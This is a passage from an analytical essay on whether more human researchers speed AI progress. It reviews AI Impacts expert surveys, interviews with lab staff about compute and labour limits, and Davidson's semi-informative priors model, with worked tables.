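The opposite could happen if AI systems take over only part of the work. Suppose a project needs two weeks of deciding what to try and interpreting results, and eight weeks of programming and running experiments. A researcher can complete five projects in a 50-week working year. If AI systems do the eight weeks of routine work, the same researcher can complete 25, and each newcomer adds five times as much research as before.

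This requires five times as many experiments. If the company can't get the chips to run them, a newcomer can help only by choosing better experiments than its current staff and AI systems would. A few people with excellent judgement would then be very valuable, but hiring hundreds of average researchers would achieve little.

Automation could also make it easier to enter AI from a neighbouring field. A neuroscientist or statistician who can leave the programming to an AI system has less to learn before starting useful work, which should reduce the pivot penalty. But today's models have learned from much of the published work in neuroscience, statistics and physics, so outsiders who mainly bring knowledge from journals will have less to add than Vapnik or Hopfield did. They would need to offer something harder to find in print, such as a sense of which problems are worth years of work.

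This advantage may be temporary. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* presents a model in which the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI improves. If the human part of each project in the example fell from two weeks to two days, a newcomer could oversee 125 projects a year, given enough chips. Once AI systems could also do those two days of work, another person would add no more than another copy of the software. The value of human newcomers could rise steeply for a while and then collapse, so someone who began retraining during the rise might finish too late to contribute much.

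## What AI researchers and forecasters say about the field's inputs

Companies publish little about what holds their research back, so several groups have asked AI researchers directly. Researchers know from experience whether their projects are usually delayed by a lack of people, chips or ideas, but they have no experience to draw on when estimating how fast AI would have progressed if the field had been half its size.

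### Asking researchers to imagine less of everything

AI Impacts has run three surveys of people who had recently published at leading machine learning conferences. Its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gave each participant three of five questions about the field's inputs. One question was how much less AI capabilities would have progressed over the past decade with half as much researcher effort, for instance with 500 researchers "of the same quality" instead of 1,000. Three others made the same comparison for work on training data, funding and progress in algorithms. For the fifth, on computing, participants had to imagine that hardware costs had fallen 5-fold in ten years instead of 20-fold.

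Between 59 and 71 people answered each question. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues' *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed 352 people, 21 per cent of those invited. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the questions and had 738 participants, a response rate of 17 per cent, though each saw only a random selection of them.

| Imagined change | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
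|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Computing costs fall 5-fold, not 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Half the work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half the funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* received responses from 2,778 people, 15 per cent of those with working addresses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) shows the answers about inputs only in a chart. It reports that respondents thought a slower fall in computing costs would have reduced AI progress the most, and less researcher effort or less progress in algorithms the least. The version published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the finding about computing costs.

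In both the 2016 and 2022 surveys, researchers thought that having half as many researchers would have mattered less than any other change listed. If each halving of the workforce slows progress by the same proportion, the survey medians imply that 20 per cent more researchers would speed it up by 8 to 10 per cent. The medians lie between two estimates from economic data. Halving the number of researchers would reduce output by 43 per cent with the weight that Douglas and Verstyuk took from payrolls, and by 21 per cent if people account for a third of research effort.

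The table overstates the gap between researchers and computing, because the computing question describes a larger cut. By the end of the decade, the same money would have bought only a quarter as much computing as it did. If those two halvings together reduced progress by 50 per cent, one halving would reduce it by 29 per cent, almost the same as halving the number of researchers. The 2022 answers imply a reduction of 37 per cent for one halving of computing, compared with 25 per cent for halving the number of researchers. This may overcorrect, since the cut in computing starts small and averages about a half over the decade.

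Grace, Stewart and colleagues argue that the fairly even answers count against the common view that cheap computing is the main cause of progress. The 2016 answers support this argument better than the 2022 answers. However, most people answer in round numbers, so a change in the median from 30 to 25 may mean very little, especially with samples of about 70.

The questions also overlap, because funding pays for researchers, computers and data, and better algorithms come largely from research. The answers therefore don't divide the credit for AI progress into shares, and the medians for each year add up to more than 200 per cent.

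### How far to trust the answers

Grace and colleagues found more answers of 0 and 100 per cent than they expected and suspect that some people misunderstood the questions. For example, someone who wrote 100 may have meant that progress would have been just as fast.

Survey participants also had to decide for themselves what "progress" meant. METR (2025) used a stricter definition in a forecasting study. A newer model counts as a fourfold advance if it uses twice the compute and its methods need only half as much compute for the same performance. Because no single benchmark can compare models of very different ability, METR imagined a panel of experts deciding when two models perform equally well. A participant who thought of progress as benchmark scores might answer differently from one who used METR's definition, even if they agreed about everything that had happened.

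People also misjudge counterfactuals about their own recent work. In a METR study from early 2025, participants overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average (METR, 2026). Judging how a whole field would have developed over ten years without half its members is much harder, and nobody can check the answer.

Wording can shift the forecasts in these surveys by decades. In 2023, the combined forecasts gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. AI Impacts asked the questions about inputs in only one way, so we don't know how much those answers depend on the phrasing.

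The sample may also have too few people who have run short of chips at a large company. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that industry researchers were only 61 per cent as common among participants as among people who had ignored the invitation.

AI experts are not necessarily good at forecasting AI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues point out that participants in their survey gave very different answers to many questions, which limits how many of those answers can be close to the truth. Judging the past is a different task, but it requires the same understanding of what makes AI advance.

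The survey question is about losing a typical half of the field, so even perfect answers would not settle how much an inflow helps. People who join during a boom may be less suited to AI than those already in it, or they may know something that the others don't. The surveys are reasonable evidence that AI researchers don't regard a shortage of people as the main limit on progress, but poor evidence about physicists or neuroscientists in particular.

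### Five researchers on what limits the pace

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that thought 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. In this scenario, compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate, and the copies ran on their own chips.

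Most of the five thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit. Their estimates of the overall pace ranged from about 2 to 20 times normal. One expected ten years of progress to take four or five years, while another expected sixty years' worth to take three.

On these estimates, a 20 per cent increase in labour would speed up progress by only 2 to 8 per cent if every percentage increase had the same effect. That probably understates the benefit of a small inflow, because a company would run out of chips for experiments long before its labour grew 900-fold.

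One researcher said in an interview that experiments were already waiting in a queue, so newcomers with ideas for large experiments would mostly make the queue longer. Small experiments depend more on how fast people can write the code, so extra programmers would help. But results from small experiments don't always hold for larger models. For instance, training on human ratings works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2.

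Another interviewee warned that extra engineers can slow a project by creating work for one another, such as code to review. Unlike duplicated research, this problem would arise even if every newcomer had an original idea.

The five disagreed most about the gains from better planning. One thought that running experiments at a smaller scale whenever possible would make them 5 per cent faster, and another thought it would make them ten times faster. If the second estimate is right, newcomers with good judgement about experiments would be especially valuable.

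Five people are far too few to represent the field. Forethought found them through its own professional contacts and says their views best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviews predate most of the growth in AI systems that do research. METR's tentative estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was close to the bottom of the interviewees' range, although people still did much of the work there. This suggests that the interviewees' lowest estimates for a fully automated company were too cautious.

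### Turning researchers into odds

Davidson's 2021 report treats AI research as a series of failed trials. It starts from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for events that have never happened, which gives the next trial a 1 in (n + 2) chance of success after n failures. The rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth in 1956 a 50 per cent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years.

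Davidson found this absurd and chose a lower starting chance by looking at other ambitious technologies that scientists had tried to build. He favours a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. He calls the result "semi-informative" because it uses some evidence from history but none about how close today's AI is to AGI.

In the version based on researchers, a trial is a 1 per cent increase in all researcher-years so far. One person's work for a year is therefore a tenth of a trial in a field with 1,000 researcher-years behind it, and a thousandth in a field with 100,000. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines"* (2022) explains that this version assumes each 1 per cent improvement in AI technology has the same chance of producing AGI.

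Suppose that a field has used 100,000 researcher-years, that 10,000 people will work in it this year, and that the next trial has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The number of trials over the next ten years is

m = ln(new total / old total) / ln(1.01),

and the chance of at least one success is m / (999 + m).

| Change in the number of researchers | Researcher-years after ten years | Trials | Chance of success |
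|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 10% a year | 259,000 | 96 | 8.8% |
| Jumps 20%, then grows 10% a year | 291,000 | 107 | 9.7% |
| The same, but newcomers do half as much | 275,000 | 102 | 9.3% |
| Grows 20% a year | 360,000 | 129 | 11.4% |

Doubling the growth rate adds 63 per cent to the work done during the decade but raises the chance of success by less than a third. The 20 per cent inflow raises that chance by about one percentage point and gets the field to 259,000 researcher-years about 14 months sooner. Those months would matter more to someone who wanted AGI soon than the change in the odds suggests.

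### Whether one trial is as good as another

The table's third row adjusts for newcomers who do less useful work, the kind of quality adjustment that *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) recommended. The arithmetic is simple, but nobody knows how much each newcomer contributes.

Differences in method are harder to account for than differences in ability. Davidson's formula assumes that all trials have the same unknown chance of success, so every failure lowers the estimated odds for the next person, whatever that person tries. But thirty years of failure with hand-written rules is weak evidence about what a statistician could do with a program that learns from data.

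Suppose the first trial of a method had a 1 in 500 chance of success, and 500 failures have lowered the chance for the next trial to 1 in 1,000. If a physicist arrives with an untried method that looks as promising as the old one did at first, its chance is still 1 in 500, so the physicist's work is worth twice as much as anyone else's. But people may have ignored the new method because it looked hopeless, and its chance could be far below 1 in 1,000. Someone has to judge the method itself, which a count of researchers doesn't help with.

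The value of a trial also depends on the field's other inputs, so a year's work on convolutional networks could achieve much more in 2012 than in 1989. Davidson models researchers and compute separately, then averages the results, giving time, researchers and compute a weight of 30 per cent each and the possibility that AGI is impossible the remaining 10 per cent. The average allows for uncertainty about which input matters, but it does not show what happens when a field has plenty of one and too little of another.

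Davidson also tried a version in which AGI requires several separate achievements. This assumption lowers the chance of success in the field's early decades but hardly changes the estimate for 2036. It would matter more for judging the effect of newcomers, since extra people can't help with a goal that the field has already reached. A hundred more experts on image recognition would add little if the remaining problem were how AI systems can keep learning after training.

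### The 2021 forecast after five years

Davidson's overall estimate was an 8 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 per cent. By December 2026, no AI system could do virtually every cognitive task as well as any human, and the forecast period had ten years left.

The method has aged badly in one respect, because it treats a year that produced a far better model the same as a year that produced nothing, as long as neither produced AGI. In the version based on calendar years, the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 4 per cent at the end of 2020. Six more years without AGI lower it to 10/380, or 2.6 per cent, although AI systems improved enormously in those years. The version based on researchers has the same flaw but fares better, because it counts more trials when the number of researchers grows faster, and the leading companies expanded their staff much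 faster than the 11 per cent a year Davidson assumed for the field.

Epoch AI's guide noted in 2022 that the framework ignored how far AI still was from AGI, and concluded that the framework's near-term forecasts were too high. That was a fair criticism at the time, but four years later the same omission is more likely to make the forecasts too low.

Forecasters who took the state of AI into account changed their forecasts quickly. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the median date for AGI on the forecasting website Metaculus was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. Davidson's model put it after 2100. The definitions of AGI differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of seventy years. Davidson intended the estimate as a starting point for people to update with other evidence, and since 2021 that evidence has mattered much more than the number of researchers.
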